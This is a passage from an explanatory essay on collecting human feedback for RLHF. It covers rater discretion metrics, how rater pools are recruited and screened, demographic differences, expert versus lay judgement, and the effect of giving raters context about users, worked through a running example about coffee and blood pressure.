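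*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on sixty years of behavioural research in which people gave answers without holding an opinion, made up preferences on the spot from cues around them, and understood identical questions differently. The paper argues that these problems are common in the value judgements that matter most in training AI. If so, a guideline partly creates the preference that the developer is trying to measure, and better wording can't uncover an opinion that the rater never had.

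### Raters and judges

Raters will meet cases that the guidelines don't settle, whatever the developer writes. Buyl and colleagues define discretion as the latitude raters have to decide which AI behaviour is "better" in light of the developer's goals and principles, and compare it with the discretion of judges. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished rules, which either apply to a case or don't, from principles, which a judge has to weigh against one another. A ban on threats works like a rule, but "be helpful" and "avoid harm" are principles, so a rater choosing between the coffee answers must decide which principle weighs more.

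Judges and raters both apply general words to cases nobody foresaw, and both must treat similar cases alike while attending to the details of each. But a judge decides a few cases with serious consequences, while raters make an enormous number of small decisions whose combined effect is hard to see. Courts also build precedents gradually, which leaves time to review and correct them, whereas a model trained on a bad rating can repeat the mistake in millions of conversations at once.

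The rater's decision also affects the assistant only indirectly. The reward model has to learn how the rater weighs principles, and the assistant then has to learn this from the reward model, so errors can arise at either step. Judges also hear from the people in a dispute, whereas the user can't correct a rater who has misunderstood the request.

Buyl and colleagues accept, as legal theorists do, that some discretion is necessary. But they criticize developers for neither limiting it properly nor recording how raters use it.

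### Measuring discretion

To measure discretion, Buyl and colleagues compare a rater's choice with the answer that better fits each principle. The value p(a) is 1 if rater a chooses the first answer, −1 if she chooses the second and 0 if she has no preference. Similarly, p(c) is 1 if the first answer better fits principle c, −1 if the second does and 0 if neither does. The product p(a) × p(c) is 1 when the rater chooses the answer that better fits the principle, and −1 when she chooses the other one.

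Every comparison then falls into one of three cases. In consensus, at least one principle favours an answer and no principle favours the other, which according to the researchers leaves the rater no discretion. In conflict, two principles favour different answers, and the rater must decide which principle matters more. In indifference, no principle favours either answer, and she is free to choose for any reason or none.

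A developer can't easily fix both gaps and conflicts by rewriting the guidelines. Adding principles leaves fewer comparisons without guidance but probably creates more conflicts. Removing controversial principles or making them more specific reduces conflicts but may leave more comparisons that no principle covers.

The first metric, arbitrariness, is how often a rater goes against a consensus:

DA(a) = Pr(p(a) × p(c) = −1 for some principle c | consensus and p(a) ≠ 0)

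The second, supremacy, is how often principle c wins when it conflicts with principle d:

PS(c over d) = Pr(p(a) × p(c) = 1 | p(c) × p(d) = −1 and p(a) ≠ 0)

The researchers then turn these win rates into a priority weight w for each principle, much as chess ratings summarise the results of many games. They choose the weights so that σ(w(c) − w(d)) comes as close as possible to PS(c over d), counting frequent conflicts more heavily. The function σ is the same one that links rewards to choices in the Bradley–Terry formula. With only two principles, if "avoid harm" beat "be helpful" in 80% of their conflicts, its weight would be higher by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. In full, the weights maximise this sum over all pairs of principles, where f(c,d) is how often c and d conflict:

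Σ f(c,d) × [PS(c over d) × ln σ(w(c) − w(d)) + PS(d over c) × ln σ(w(d) − w(c))]

A principle that always wins gets an infinitely high weight, and one that always loses gets an infinitely low one.

The last metric, discrepancy, compares the order in which two raters, or a rater and a model, rank the principles:

DD(a, b) = (1 − τ) / 2

Here τ is Kendall's rank correlation, corrected for ties. A discrepancy of 0 means the rankings are identical, and 1 means one is the reverse of the other. If there are no ties, the discrepancy is the share of pairs of principles whose order differs between the two rankings.

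### What the two datasets showed

Buyl and colleagues applied the metrics to 2,354 comparisons from the harmlessness part of hh-rlhf, the dataset Anthropic collected in 2022, and to 16,422 from PKU-SafeRLHF. Neither dataset comes with a complete list of the principles its raters followed, so the researchers borrowed 21 principles from a separate project, Collective Constitutional AI. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o judge which answer better fitted each principle, with the option to reply that neither did.

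The principles conflicted in 15–20% of comparisons. In one case, a user with no work experience wanted to invent some for a résumé to get a job as a lawyer. One reply offered to help fix the résumé, and the other asked whether the résumé was bad because the user hadn't done the things it claimed. GPT-4o judged that the offer of help fit "be helpful" better and that the question fit "prioritize common good" better. The rater chose the question, but the comparison doesn't record why. She may have thought that the user needed to be steered away from fraud, or she may have cared more about future clients than about the user.

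The remaining 80–85% were cases of consensus or indifference. Human raters went against the consensus in 28.9% of the consensus cases in hh-rlhf and 14.4% of those in PKU-SafeRLHF. The table gives the results for people and models as percentages, with discrepancy measured against the human raters' overall choices.

| Who chose the answer | Arbitrariness, hh-rlhf | Arbitrariness, PKU-SafeRLHF | Discrepancy, hh-rlhf | Discrepancy, PKU-SafeRLHF |
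|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters, overall choice | 28.9 | 14.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Human raters, helpfulness only | – | 20.0 | – | 25.6 |
| Human raters, safety only | – | 14.0 | – | 32.1 |
| Reward model built on Llama-3 8B | 21.8 | 13.6 | 14.3 | 15.9 |
| Reward model built on Mistral-7B | 22.9 | 13.1 | 20.5 | 16.1 |
| Most downloaded reward model | 21.0 | 18.3 | 28.4 | 36.3 |
| Llama-3 8B before RLHF | 66.1 | 48.2 | 69.0 | 51.3 |
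| Llama-3 8B after RLHF | 67.3 | 50.3 | 71.2 | 51.9 |
| Mistral-7B before RLHF | 7.99 | 58.7 | 39.1 | 42.3 |
| Mistral-7B after RLHF | 9.05 | 60.1 | 43.9 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6 | 7.67 | 52.8 | 16.1 |
| GPT-4o | 0.65 | 0.93 | 35.1 | 25.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3 | 6.9 | 36.6 | 22.2 |

"Arbitrary" is too strong for some of these choices. A consensus can consist of one principle that favours an answer while the other 20 favour neither. If that principle is "avoid professional advice", choosing a useful medical answer counts as arbitrary. In PKU-SafeRLHF, raters judging only helpfulness went against the consensus more often than raters judging only safety (20.0% versus 14.0%). Many of the 21 principles concern harm, which the helpfulness raters had been told to leave aside, so some of their "arbitrary" choices may have followed their guidelines.

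GPT-4o decided what the consensus was, which further limits the result. Its own choices went against that consensus less than 1% of the time, far less often than anyone else's. Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that this may favour GPT-4o's perspective over human values, and that applying even a single principle such as "reject cruelty" takes discretion. They swapped the order of the answers and excluded the few cases where this changed GPT-4o's verdict. This removes errors caused by answer order, but a model can misread a principle or a user the same way in both orders. GPT-4o, like the raters, had only the conversation to judge from, so a rater who correctly guessed what the user needed could still go against its consensus.

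Anthropic's open instructions may explain the higher arbitrariness in hh-rlhf, but the figures can't establish this because the two datasets also contain different requests and answers. To test it, an experiment would have to give similar raters the same comparisons under different guidelines.

When principles conflicted, the hh-rlhf raters sided most consistently with rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. "Be helpful" and "be obedient" ranked near the bottom. The comparisons came from the harmlessness part of the dataset, so these rankings don't show that raters cared little about users. Some pairs of principles conflicted only a handful of times, which makes the win rates for those pairs unreliable.

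In PKU-SafeRLHF, raters' overall choices implied a ranking somewhat closer to their helpfulness judgements than to their safety judgements. The researchers take this to mean that helpfulness had priority, but each of the two gaps has a standard error of about four points, so the difference between them could be due to chance.

The researchers' reward models learned the human ranking of principles fairly well. The best one on hh-rlhf had a discrepancy of 14.3%, which means it ordered about 30 of the 210 possible pairs of principles differently. RLHF didn't bring the language models themselves any closer to the human ranking. The researchers call this an open problem, but they measured closeness by asking each model which of two answers was better. RLHF trains a model to write answers, and a model could learn to write what raters like without becoming a good judge of other answers.

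### The coffee answers under loose and tight guidelines

A loose guideline might tell raters only to choose the more helpful answer. Suppose six of ten raters choose A and four choose B, as before. The reward gap is again about 0.41 in favour of A. Of the 45 pairs of raters, 21 agree, or 47%.

The developer now tightens the guideline and tells raters to prefer, for any health question, the answer that warns people at special risk. Nine raters choose B and one overlooks the warning. Agreement rises to 36 of the 45 pairs of raters, or 80%, and the reward gap becomes ln 9, or about 2.2, in favour of B. The ratings look much better, although the raters know no more about the user than before.

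The tight guideline becomes a problem when raters do learn something about the user. Suppose she mentioned earlier that her blood pressure is normal and that she wants a short list of benefits for a school poster. Most raters would choose A under the loose guideline, but they would still have to choose B under the tight one, because the developer has already decided what everyone who asks about health needs.

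Rating data can show whether a guideline is too loose or too tight. When it is too loose, raters often disagree with each other. If each rater makes the same choice when shown the same pair again, the raters probably have different standards or picture different users. If their choices keep changing, they may be guessing. When the guideline is too tight, raters agree with each other and match the developer's own test answers, but their choices hardly change when the developer adds information about the user, and they differ from the choices of the people who sent the requests. A developer that checks only agreement will mistake an overly tight guideline for an improvement.

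A developer can set the priorities in the guideline and still leave raters to interpret what the user needs. In the earlier calculation, p was the chance that the user needs the warning, L the harm of leaving it out and c the nuisance of including it unnecessarily. The warning is better when p exceeds c/(L + c). If the developer decides that L is 20 times c, the threshold is 1/21, or just under 5%. The developer can then instruct raters to prefer the warning if they think that more than about one in twenty people sending this request in this situation would need it.

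A rater who sees a mention of blood-pressure tablets would put the chance close to 100%, while one who reads about the school poster would put it near zero. These estimates will often be rough, but if raters also write them down, the developer can tell whether two raters disagree about the user or applied the threshold differently.

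## Choosing the raters

Raters who have to guess what an unseen user needs will draw on the people they know. A rater whose father takes blood-pressure tablets may think of him when she reads the coffee question, while a colleague with young, healthy friends may not consider blood pressure. A developer therefore has to decide whether a rater's age, country or profession matters enough to hire for.

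### The pools that researchers have described

OpenAI surveyed its roughly 40 InstructGPT contractors, and 19 replied. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that 14 of the 19 were under 35, only one was over 54, and 17 had a university degree. Four were Filipino, four Bangladeshi and three American, and the rest came from seven other countries. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) includes a survey of 21 raters from an earlier OpenAI project, who were more likely to be white and American.

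Anthropic's 2022 dataset contains 169,352 comparisons by 115 crowdworkers, but Zhang and colleagues note that 28 of them made most of the comparisons. Those 28 must have averaged more than 3,000 each. PKU-SafeRLHF also had 28 raters. A group this small will miss many kinds of user even if the developer picks it at random. If 5% of users have a certain illness, there is about a 24% chance (0.95^28) that none of 28 randomly chosen raters has it.

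OpenAssistant, a 2023 project, used volunteers to write conversations and judge the replies. Zhang and colleagues describe its contributors as unrepresentative and its content as mostly English and Spanish. People who volunteer to improve a chatbot are probably more interested in the technology than most chatbot users.

PRISM (2024) chose its participants more carefully. In it, 1,500 people talked to 21 models, often about subjects on which people's values differ, and each person's choices were kept separate so that other researchers could compare individuals. Community Alignment, which Zhang and colleagues collected in 2025, is larger still, with 1,192 raters in India, 703 in Brazil, 672 in the United States, 531 in Italy and 505 in France. The table uses Zhang and colleagues' figures for the three datasets.

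| Dataset | People | Comparisons | Not in English | Subset balanced by age, gender and ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2022 | 115 | 169,352 | 0% | None |
| PRISM, 2024 | 1,500 | 27,172 | 1% | 473 people in the US and UK |
| Community Alignment, 2025 | 3,603 | 233,319 | 66% | 2,215 people in all five countries |

### Who is missing

Zhang and colleagues wanted Community Alignment's raters to match the people who use generative AI in each country by age, gender, ethnicity and education. They gave a vendor target figures, and the vendor mostly invited the right mix of people. But the people who accepted and finished the work were a different mix, and in India 69% of them were men. Many raters over 55 struggled with the rating software and needed help over live video calls.

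After a second round of recruitment, the researchers chose a balanced subset in each country, leaving out 1,388 of the 3,603 raters. They still couldn't find enough older people in France and Italy. People aged 55 or over made up 17% of the French subset, which was five to ten points off the target. Since older raters were in short supply, the target must have been roughly 22–27%. In the full French pool their share was 8%, about a third of the target.

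Education was even harder to match. About 77% of the American raters had completed a degree or done graduate study, and only 8% had stopped at secondary school or earlier. The researchers gave up on matching education, so the balanced American subset is just as educated. They also required every rater to know some English, including those who judged answers in Hindi or Portuguese, so that the vendor's staff could check written explanations. The researchers warn against treating the balanced subsets as fully representative.

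These gaps matter for interpreting users' needs. Older users are more likely to take blood-pressure tablets, and users with less schooling are more likely to need plain language. A young graduate can try to imagine what both groups need, but the pool contains few older or less-schooled people who could correct her. InstructGPT's contractor pool had the same gaps, judging by the 19 contractors who answered the survey.

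### What commercial developers disclose

Much less is public about the raters behind current products. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reviews documents from about 2022 to 2025 for six families of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. Chalkidis found that developers mostly explain what form the ratings take, and give few details of how they choose and train raters or how raters' backgrounds might affect the data. He criticises the more recent documents for not disclosing how developers collected human feedback.

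The most detailed picture of OpenAI's raters in 2026 comes from the Project Lily leak, but a user can't tell from it whether any of them shared her age, country or state of health. A developer could publish demographic figures on its raters without naming them, as OpenAI did in 2022.

### Screening for agreement with the researchers

OpenAI gave people applying to be InstructGPT raters three tests and a self-assessment. Applicants marked which texts were sensitive (likely to provoke strong negative feelings), ranked several answers to real requests, and wrote their own answers to sensitive requests. They also named the topics or cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI asked this because, for legal reasons, it couldn't hire contractors by demographic group.

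According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the researchers looked for raters who agreed with them on about 75% of marks and rankings and whose written answers averaged six out of seven. The cut-offs were flexible, and the researchers made the final choice subjectively.

Similar screening is common. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) lists education and excellent English among the usual requirements, citing DeepMind's Sparrow as an example. It also describes how researchers select the raters who agree with them most as "super raters". *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes two standard tests, agreement with other raters and with experts, but adds that agreement can remain low even after screening.

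OpenAI's figures don't show that screening made raters more consistent. The raters it recruited separately for evaluation, who took no screening test, agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened group, each with a margin of error of about 1.5 points. The two groups may have judged answers of different difficulty, so this doesn't prove that screening lowers agreement. But a developer that screens raters to get consistent ratings should check that the screening works.

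The 75% cut-off was also demanding. In OpenAI's earlier summarisation project, the researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time. In an even earlier OpenAI project, the researchers gave Scale AI, a company that supplies raters, written instructions and about 100 example comparisons. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that they then agreed with Scale's raters 46% of the time on summaries and 38% on the sentiment of a text, where guessing would have given 25%. The researchers blamed part of the disagreement on the task, since people who understood it the same way still disagreed when the answers were similar.

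As Coyne points out, such a test can screen out useful raters. Suppose a test has 40 comparisons, of which 12 concern health, and the researchers assumed a healthy user in all 12. One applicant pictures people with chronic illnesses. She disagrees with the researchers on every health comparison but matches them on 25 of the other 28, so she fails with 25 out of 40 (63%). Another applicant shares the researchers' assumption and matches them on 10 of the health comparisons, but on only 21 of the others. He passes with 31 out of 40 (78%), although he did worse on the comparisons that weren't about health.

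Luck also affects the results of a test this short. An applicant who would agree with the researchers 70% of the time in the long run has a 31% chance of scoring 30 or more out of 40. One who would agree 80% of the time still has a 16% chance of scoring below 30.

To test how well applicants judge users' needs, a developer could use requests whose senders have explained what they wanted. The senders' explanations would determine the right answers, so an applicant could disagree with the researchers and still be correct.

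### Evidence that groups prefer different answers

Zhang and colleagues surveyed a nationally representative sample of 3,000 people in each of five countries. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as for travel tips or help with writing, and chose among four answers to each. Two answers reflected opposing values, one was balanced, and one was a language model's ordinary reply. For most requests, the opposing values were religious and traditional versus secular, or economic and physical security versus self-expression.

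People within each country differed widely, but the overall pattern of values was much the same in all five. The researchers suggest the pattern was similar because the requests were everyday and not political. A developer would therefore add more variety by recruiting different kinds of people within one country than by recruiting similar people in five, at least for these values and requests. The models varied far less than the people did. Nearly all the English answers from 21 models leaned towards secular and self-expressive values, and 41% of people scored at or above the models' lowest score on both scales.

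However, Americans chose the model's ordinary reply 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%. Indian and American raters could therefore produce quite different training data for the same requests, even though their values looked similar in the main analysis, which left these choices out. The gap between countries could come from the answers' style, the translations or some aspect of values that the two scales don't measure.

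Kirk and colleagues' PRISM study also reported that people from different backgrounds preferred different models. But its participants chose their own topics, and no two people judged the same request. If older participants rated a model lower, they may have disliked its answers or asked it about subjects it handled badly.

Aroyo and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in the DICES dataset by having many raters judge the safety of the same chatbot conversations. They too found differences between groups. But judging whether a conversation is unsafe is different from judging whether an answer meets a user's need, so the differences between groups may be larger or smaller when raters judge need.

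Community Alignment can't fill this gap for medical questions because its prepared requests excluded physical health, mental health, and politics. Raters could bring up these subjects themselves, but then different people judged different requests, as in PRISM.

### Evidence that demographics matter little

Other studies have found that demographic groups make similar choices. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026), a study of social advice, had 550 raters judge 2,262 dilemmas, with ten raters for each. Each dilemma had one option that displayed a particular trait, such as empathy or assertiveness, and one that went against it. In one, a manager whose team fears layoffs asks whether to admit that she is frightened too, and 90% of raters would have her hide it.

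English and American raters both chose the empathetic option 42% of the time, averaged over all the empathy dilemmas. Women chose it 41% of the time and men 43%. The researchers describe the rates as consistent across nationality, age and gender, and most comparisons support this. The clearest exception is raters aged 18 to 34, who chose the empathetic option 47% of the time, compared with 41% for those aged 45 to 54.

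The raters were mostly from the United States and the United Kingdom, so the study provides little evidence about wider cultural differences. Similar averages can also hide disagreement about individual cases. Suppose younger raters favour empathy in family dilemmas and firmness at work, while older raters do the reverse. Both groups could choose empathy 42% of the time and still give opposite advice in most cases. With only ten raters per dilemma, the researchers couldn't reliably compare groups on individual dilemmas.

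*Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (Hu and Collier, 2024) reports that people's demographic and social characteristics explained only a small share of the variation in their ratings. Orlikowski and colleagues (2023) found that adding demographic details didn't meaningfully improve predictions of individual raters' judgements. In 2025, the same group found that information about raters did improve predictions by larger language models, but mainly because it helped the models identify particular individuals.

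*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski et al., 2023) takes its name from the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. Much of this research concerns tasks such as deciding whether a comment is toxic, so it is only indirect evidence about chatbot answers.

### How both findings can be true

The two sets of findings are compatible because one is about group averages and the other is about how well a person's group predicts what that person will choose.

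Suppose a developer shows the coffee answers to 100 people under 40 and 100 people over 60. Answer B, with the blood-pressure warning, gets 40 votes from the younger group and 60 from the older one. Most researchers would consider this 20-point gap substantial.

If the developer tries to guess a person's choice from their age, its best strategy is to guess A for everyone under 40 and B for everyone over 60. It will be right 60% of the time, compared with 50% if it didn't know anyone's age. Eighty of the 200 people chose the answer that most of their age group rejected.

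Age explains only 4% of the variance in choices, despite the 20-point gap between the age groups. Half of the 200 people chose B, so the variance of the choice is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each group's average is 0.1 away from the overall average of 0.5, so the variance between groups is 0.1² = 0.01, which is 4% of 0.25.

Yet a characteristic such as age, which barely helps to predict one person's choice, can decide which answer the model learns to give when a developer adds up thousands of choices. If 90% of raters are under 40, B's expected share of the vote is 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 60% = 42%, and A wins. If 90% are over 60, B's share is 58%, and B wins. The reward gap in the Bradley–Terry formula is about 0.32 in both cases, in favour of A in the first and B in the second.

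The developer should care about the make-up of the whole pool but shouldn't expect any one rater to represent her group. Hiring a single rater over 60 wouldn't ensure that someone thinks of the warning, because four in ten people over 60 would also choose A. A developer that knows a user's age still can't tell which answer she would prefer, and would learn far more from knowing that she takes blood-pressure tablets.

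### Experts and lay raters

Most raters lack the knowledge to judge some answers. OpenAI generally told InstructGPT's raters to skip requests that required expertise they lacked, although the raters sometimes used a translation service to judge simple requests in languages they didn't speak. Skipping keeps uninformed guesses out of the data, but it also leaves fewer comparisons on specialised subjects, where users may be least able to spot a mistake.

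Credentialed experts can evaluate these answers, but they may misjudge what a layperson can use, because people who know a subject well find it hard to imagine not knowing it. This problem is often called the curse of knowledge.

Suppose a woman with high blood pressure asks a model about coffee, and it offers two accurate answers. One explains that caffeine causes a transient rise in systolic pressure, to which habitual consumers develop partial tolerance. The other says that coffee can push her blood pressure up for a few hours, that she shouldn't drink it just before measuring, and that she should ask her doctor how much is safe. A cardiologist rating the answers may prefer the first because it is more precise, even though a patient may only be able to act on the second.

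Lay raters have the opposite weakness. They can tell whether they understand an answer but often can't tell whether it is true, so they may prefer an answer that is clear and confident but wrong. The patient would choose well between the two answers above, but she might still choose the plainer one if it gave a dangerous limit.

A developer can find out how large this problem is by asking clinicians and patients which answers they prefer from the same set. The clinicians should also mark errors and dangerous omissions, and the patients should explain in their own words what they would do next. Preferences alone wouldn't explain a disagreement between the groups, because the patients might have missed an error or the clinicians might have overvalued technical detail. If patients like an answer but misunderstand what to do, the developer can't safely rely on either group's preference.

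Clinicians can then remove answers that are wrong or unsafe, and patients can choose among the rest. Answers that omit a warning are harder to deal with, because the same omission can be dangerous for one user and a relief for another. Clinicians can judge the harm of leaving the warning out and have some evidence about how many users need it, but users know better how much an unnecessary warning annoys them.

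### Matching the pool to the judgement

Which raters a developer should choose depends on what it wants from them. People who think like its own staff are well suited to questions of tone or company policy, but they have no special advantage in judging users' needs.

A representative sample of the public suits questions that affect everyone, such as political controversies. Its results are easier to defend to people who weren't asked, and random sampling protects the developer from its own assumptions about which groups matter. But a product's users differ from the public. In one project, Zhang and colleagues used national samples for their survey and aimed to represent users of generative AI in Community Alignment. A developer that calls a sample representative should say which population it represents.

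Experts are hard to replace when an answer may contain errors that lay raters can't detect. Because experts cost more, a developer has reason to save them for checking facts and risks, where their training helps, and to have lay raters judge clarity and length.

People who resemble the expected users are the best starting point for judging what users need, because they are more likely to share those users' circumstances and to notice when an answer assumes something false about those users. The evidence for this is mostly indirect. The studies of group differences show that the choice of raters can affect which answers win, but not that raters who resemble users interpret their requests more accurately.

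The developer also has to decide which similarities between raters and users matter. Age and gender are easy to record, but for health questions it is more useful to know whether a rater has the illness being asked about, and for legal questions whether she has ever dealt with a court. When hiring, the developer may also find it easier to ask about such experience than about demographic group, although health is a sensitive subject and the law may restrict questions about it.

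A pool of raters that matches the proportions of users can include too few people from a small group. If 5% of users have a certain heart condition, a pool of 100 would include about five raters with it. If the group were evenly split between two responses, the result from five randomly chosen members would typically be off by about 22 percentage points. With 20 members, the typical error would fall to about 11 points. A developer can therefore hire more people from the group than its share of users, and correct for this when combining the ratings.

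## Telling raters about the user and the situation

A rater who has high blood pressure is more likely to think of it when she reads "Is coffee good for you?", but she still can't tell whether the user has it. Choosing suitable raters only improves their guesses. A developer can also give raters facts about the user, so they have less to guess.

### What short requests leave out

People shorten their requests to save time, or because they aren't sure what they need to know. Someone who wants a five-day itinerary for Switzerland may not mention their budget or that their family is coming. "How do antibiotics work against bacteria?" could come from a schoolchild or a nurse. A parent who asks how long it will take a child in therapy to speak may omit the child's age and diagnosis, and nobody can give a useful estimate without them. People who ask for a summary often don't mention who will read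 it. A rater who doesn't have this information has to make her own assumptions.

Researchers call such requests underspecified. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024), the source of the coffee question, examined 3,580 requests from five datasets used to compare models. The researchers let GPT-4o give each request several labels, and it labelled 76% open-ended, 27% closed-ended, 19% subjective, 18% incomplete and just under 2% ambiguous. The open-ended figure exaggerates the problem, because a request to summarise recent mRNA research has many good answers, and a rater may recognise one without knowing who asked. But a rater can't judge an answer to "What is the best team in the league?" without knowing which league.

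Three models then judged which requests needed context, and all three agreed that 1,881 of them (53%) did. For each of these, a model wrote up to ten follow-up questions with possible answers, such as "Do you have hypertension?" (high blood pressure). The researchers kept only the questions that all three models judged important, an average of about nine per request. GPT-4o then chose one answer to each question, avoiding contradictions, to produce a description of an imaginary user.

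People checked a sample of these questions and answers. They found about 90% of the answer sets realistic but only 76% of the questions important, although every question had passed the three models' test.

### What changed when raters had context

Malaviya and colleagues compared three settings. In the first, neither the raters nor the models writing the answers had any context. In the second, only the raters had it, and in the third, both did. For each of three pairs of models, three people judged the answers to 100 requests in each setting, which produced 2,700 ratings. Panels of five AI judges rated answers to the full set of requests.

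The table gives agreement as a percentage, measured as the average share of ratings that matched the most common rating for the same request.

| Models compared | Who judged | No context | Context for raters only | Context for raters and models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | People | 70.7 | 75.0 | 76.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | People | 66.0 | 71.3 | 74.7 |
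| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | People | 71.3 | 74.0 | 74.3 |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | AI judges | 68.0 | 78.3 | 74.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | AI judges | 64.0 | 74.6 | 74.9 |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | AI judges | 73.2 | 81.0 | 75.9 |

Agreement rose in every case, by about 3 to 9 points for people and 3 to 11 for AI judges. All six gains for AI judges were statistically significant, but only one of the six for people was (from 66.0% to 74.7%). People judged far fewer requests, so a real gain would have been harder to detect.

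The percentages overstate how much the raters agreed, because even random choices would produce high scores. If three people tossed coins to choose between two answers, all three would agree a quarter of the time and two of the three would agree the rest of the time, for an average score of 75%. If they picked at random among A, B and a tie, they would score 63%. Human agreement was within this range without context and near the top of it with context. Five AI judges tossing coins would score only 69%, so the same percentage is stronger evidence of real agreement for them than for people.

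The experiment also changed the raters' procedure, along with their information. Human raters with context checked both answers against every fact about the user before choosing one, while those without context chose without this step. The AI judges had instructions to prefer the answer that satisfied more of the facts. Some of the extra agreement may therefore come from working through a checklist. A developer could test this by giving another group the same facts without the checklist.

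On requests where one answer satisfied more of the facts than the other, people agreed 77–83% of the time. The paper lists gains of 9 to 15 points for these requests, but its baseline figures are the same as those for the AI judges, so the gains seem to come from comparing people with AI.

Context also reversed some rankings. People preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-4o by 49% to 40% without context, and by 51% to 41% when only the raters had it. When the models had it too, people preferred GPT-4o by 53% to 33%. The ranking of Gemma and Jamba reversed in the same way. Giving context only to the raters reversed none of the human rankings, but it changed the AI judges' preference in all three pairs.

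Gemini's lead without context was 40 wins to 33, which could easily be luck. The later reversal is also weak evidence of how people interpret requests, because the answers had changed. GPT-4o may have made better use of the facts.

Raters with context cited surface features such as style, tone and length less often, by 5 to 7 percentage points, and cited content more often. This is encouraging, although the checklist had just directed their attention to content.

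Malaviya and colleagues also tested which users a model's default answers suit. GPT-4o answered requests without context, and Gemini 1.5 Pro rated how relevant each answer would be to different kinds of people. The ratings were higher for Western, middle- and high-income, and young or middle-aged users. When people rated 75 of the requests, their ratings correlated with Gemini's at 0.65 for age, 0.53 for culture and only 0.28 for income, so the evidence about income is the weakest. If the pattern is real, a rater who pictures a well-off Western user will rarely notice that an answer assumes one.

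The study's main limitation is that models generated the context. Agreement among raters about an imaginary user with high blood pressure doesn't show that they understand the real person who asked about coffee, who may not have high blood pressure.

### The coffee answers with one more line

Suppose the user had written, "I have high blood pressure. Is coffee good for you?" Without the first sentence, six raters in ten chose answer A, the list of benefits. With it, nearly all should choose B, which contains the warning, because they no longer have to estimate the chance that she needs it. But B was written for people in general, and she may want to know how many cups are safe. A better comparison would also give the model the extra sentence and have raters judge its new answers.

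The reward model also has to receive that sentence. Suppose 100 users ask about coffee and ten of them have high blood pressure. Raters know which ten, and choose B for them and A for the other 90. If the developer trains the reward model on the bare question, the gap will be ln(90/10), or about 2.2 in favour of A. It was 0.41 when raters were guessing and split six to four. Training on the bare question therefore gives the assistant a stronger incentive to leave out the warning for everyone, even though the raters are better informed. If the extra sentence stays in the request, the reward model can learn to favour B for the ten users and A for the rest.

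Raters also shouldn't have facts that the assistant won't have when people use it. If the raters know about the illness but the assistant doesn't, choosing B rewards the assistant for a lucky guess.

### Letting the assistant ask

An assistant that lacks a fact can ask the user for it, but Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suggest that ordinary rating discourages this. A rater who sees only the next reply has to compare a complete answer with a question that hasn't yet helped the user, and may prefer the answer even if it rests on a guess about what the user meant.

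One proposal is for raters to answer the model's clarifying question themselves, read its next reply and then judge whether the exchange gave them what they wanted. The developer combines these judgements and favours the reply that satisfies the most raters. If a question and a direct answer satisfy equally many, the developer favours the direct answer, which discourages needless questions.

The researchers tested this with simulated raters and users. They used short factual questions from Google searches, for which people had already recorded the possible answers. They treated each answer as the one a different user expected. People looking for alternative readings had found more than one reading in about 56% of these questions, so ambiguity may be much more common than GPT-4o's figure of 2%, although the two sets of requests differ.

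The table shows F1 scores on 1,960 test questions. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and rises as a model gives more of the expected answers and fewer wrong ones.

| What the model does | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, before preference training | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, trained on single-turn preferences | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
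| Always asks, trained on later-turn preferences | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, before preference training | 21.3 | 28.2 | 20.3 |
| Chooses whether to ask, trained on later-turn preferences | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Judging later turns added 4.4 to 5.6 points over single-turn preferences. However, the single-turn scores came from an existing reward model trained on general conversations, while the later-turn scores came from checking replies against the expected answers to these questions. Some of the gain may come from more relevant feedback.

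Both methods also compared one clarifying question with another, so this result doesn't test whether raters prefer a guess to a question. The models that could choose whether to ask provide more direct evidence. After later-turn training, the Llama 2 version asked in 56% of cases, up from 12%, and the other two also asked more often. But Zhang, Knox and Choi didn't train a matching version on single-turn preferences, so their explanation for why assistants guess is still a conjecture.

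The Llama 2 version wasn't very good at deciding when to ask, either. People had labeled which questions were ambiguous, and its decisions matched those labels 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for asking equally often but at random.

Unlike simulated users, real users may ignore a clarifying question or be annoyed by it. The earlier coffee calculation can include that annoyance. Let q be the nuisance of answering a clarifying question. As before, p is the chance that the user has high blood pressure, L the harm of omitting a needed warning and c the nuisance of an unnecessary one. If the user answers truthfully and the assistant then replies well, asking is best when q is smaller than both pL and (1 − p)c. If p is one in ten and L is 20c, q must be below 0.9c. A short question may be about as annoying as a short warning, so simply including the warning would be reasonable. Asking makes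 more sense when a single reply can't cover the possibilities, as with the child in therapy.

### Which context to give, and what it costs

The easiest real context to give raters is a sentence about the user's purpose, such as "I'm deciding whether to give up coffee." Raters can read it in seconds, and it reveals little about the user. But the user has to write it, and many won't bother. If a rater writes it instead, it is still a guess about what the user wants.

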